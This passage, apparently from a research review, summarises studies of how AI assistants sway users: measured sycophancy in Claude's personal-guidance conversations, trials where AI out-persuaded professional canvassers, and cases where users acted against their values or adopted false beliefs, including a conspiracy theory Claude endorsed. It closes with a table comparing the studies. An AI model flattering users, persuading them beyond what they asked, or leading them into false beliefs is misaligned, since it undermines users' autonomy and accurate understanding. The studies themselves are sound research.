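Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they didn't, which suggests that users also influence Claude's advice.

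Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against written principles, so the grades did not depend on what happened to any user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship conversations, though other changes between the models may have contributed.

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next. It found that 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, including from friends, family and professionals. Users whose advice is sealed would probably often seek help elsewhere too.

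### Assistants that set out to persuade

The clearest evidence that a language model can change behaviour comes from trials that aimed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports several. In typed conversations, AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people or elite debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

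AI also had a larger effect than canvassers on donations to charity. Compared with a control group, talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 percentage points, while talking to AI raised them by 16.6 to 26.0 points (95% confidence interval). People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques that the researchers listed in advance, including giving information about what a donation would achieve.

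The difference between what people did after a conversation and what a control group did resembles an influence effect. B's invented 18 points would fall within the range for AI. But persuading someone to donate is probably easier than changing whether they stay in their job. The AI was also meant to persuade people, so the trials don't show whether an assistant rewarded for accurate forecasts would learn to persuade them.

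Personalisation may matter less here than one might expect. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring political arguments to each person had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its training or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions. In the British trial, personal information raised the rate at which people said they followed the advice by only 4 points.

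### Signs of action in ordinary conversations

People sometimes return to an assistant and mention that they acted on what it told them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to find people the assistant might have led to believe something false or act against their own values. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest for this risk. If the risk was moderate or severe, the second model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user regretting that they had followed the assistant's suggestion.

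The study found signs that people had acted against their own values in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). Some had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later said the words weren't their own. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that people had adopted false beliefs, for instance by acting on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant. That seems right, but grading errors could also make the figures too high. If the grader wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 as containing an action the user regretted, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

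Neither figure measures how often people follow Claude's advice, because the search covered only possible harm and left out people who followed good advice and were happy with the result. The search also can't show what the people it found would have done without Claude. For example, someone who sends an angry message that Claude wrote might otherwise have written an angrier one.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. But The Decoder reports that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the output and regretted it. Ratings did not fall similarly when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they still held them. A developer who waited for users' later opinions would catch some bad advice but miss the advice that had misled them most thoroughly.

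### What each study measured

The table also includes four experiments on trained models from the previous section. Its last column shows whether training rewarded the model when outcomes matched its forecasts. For commercial models, this column is based only on published information, because developers keep many details of their training private.

No study in the table measured the foresight rate of an assistant advising real users, or the influence effect of its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts, but no users saw them in time to act. Gorny and colleagues showed some people a prediction of their own behaviour and withheld the prediction from others, which makes both measurements possible, but they used a purpose-built prediction tool rather than a language assistant.

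| Study | Uptake | Influence effect | Foresight rate | Real users | Rewarded for matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Self-reported | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| Akbulut and colleagues | In a set task | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| Naito and Shirado | No | Only of believing in a prediction | No | Yes | No real predictions |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Intentions only | No | No | Yes | None reported |
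| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Donations | Similar comparison, but no forecasts | No | Yes | No forecasts |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| Sharma and colleagues | Only when users mentioned it | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| Han and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No, for hearts |
| Liang and colleagues | Purchases | No | No | Yes, in a set task | No, for ratings after simulated outcomes |
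| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through harmful actions | No | No, simulated | No, for ratings |
| Turtel and colleagues | No users | No | Yes, as a Brier score | No users | Yes |
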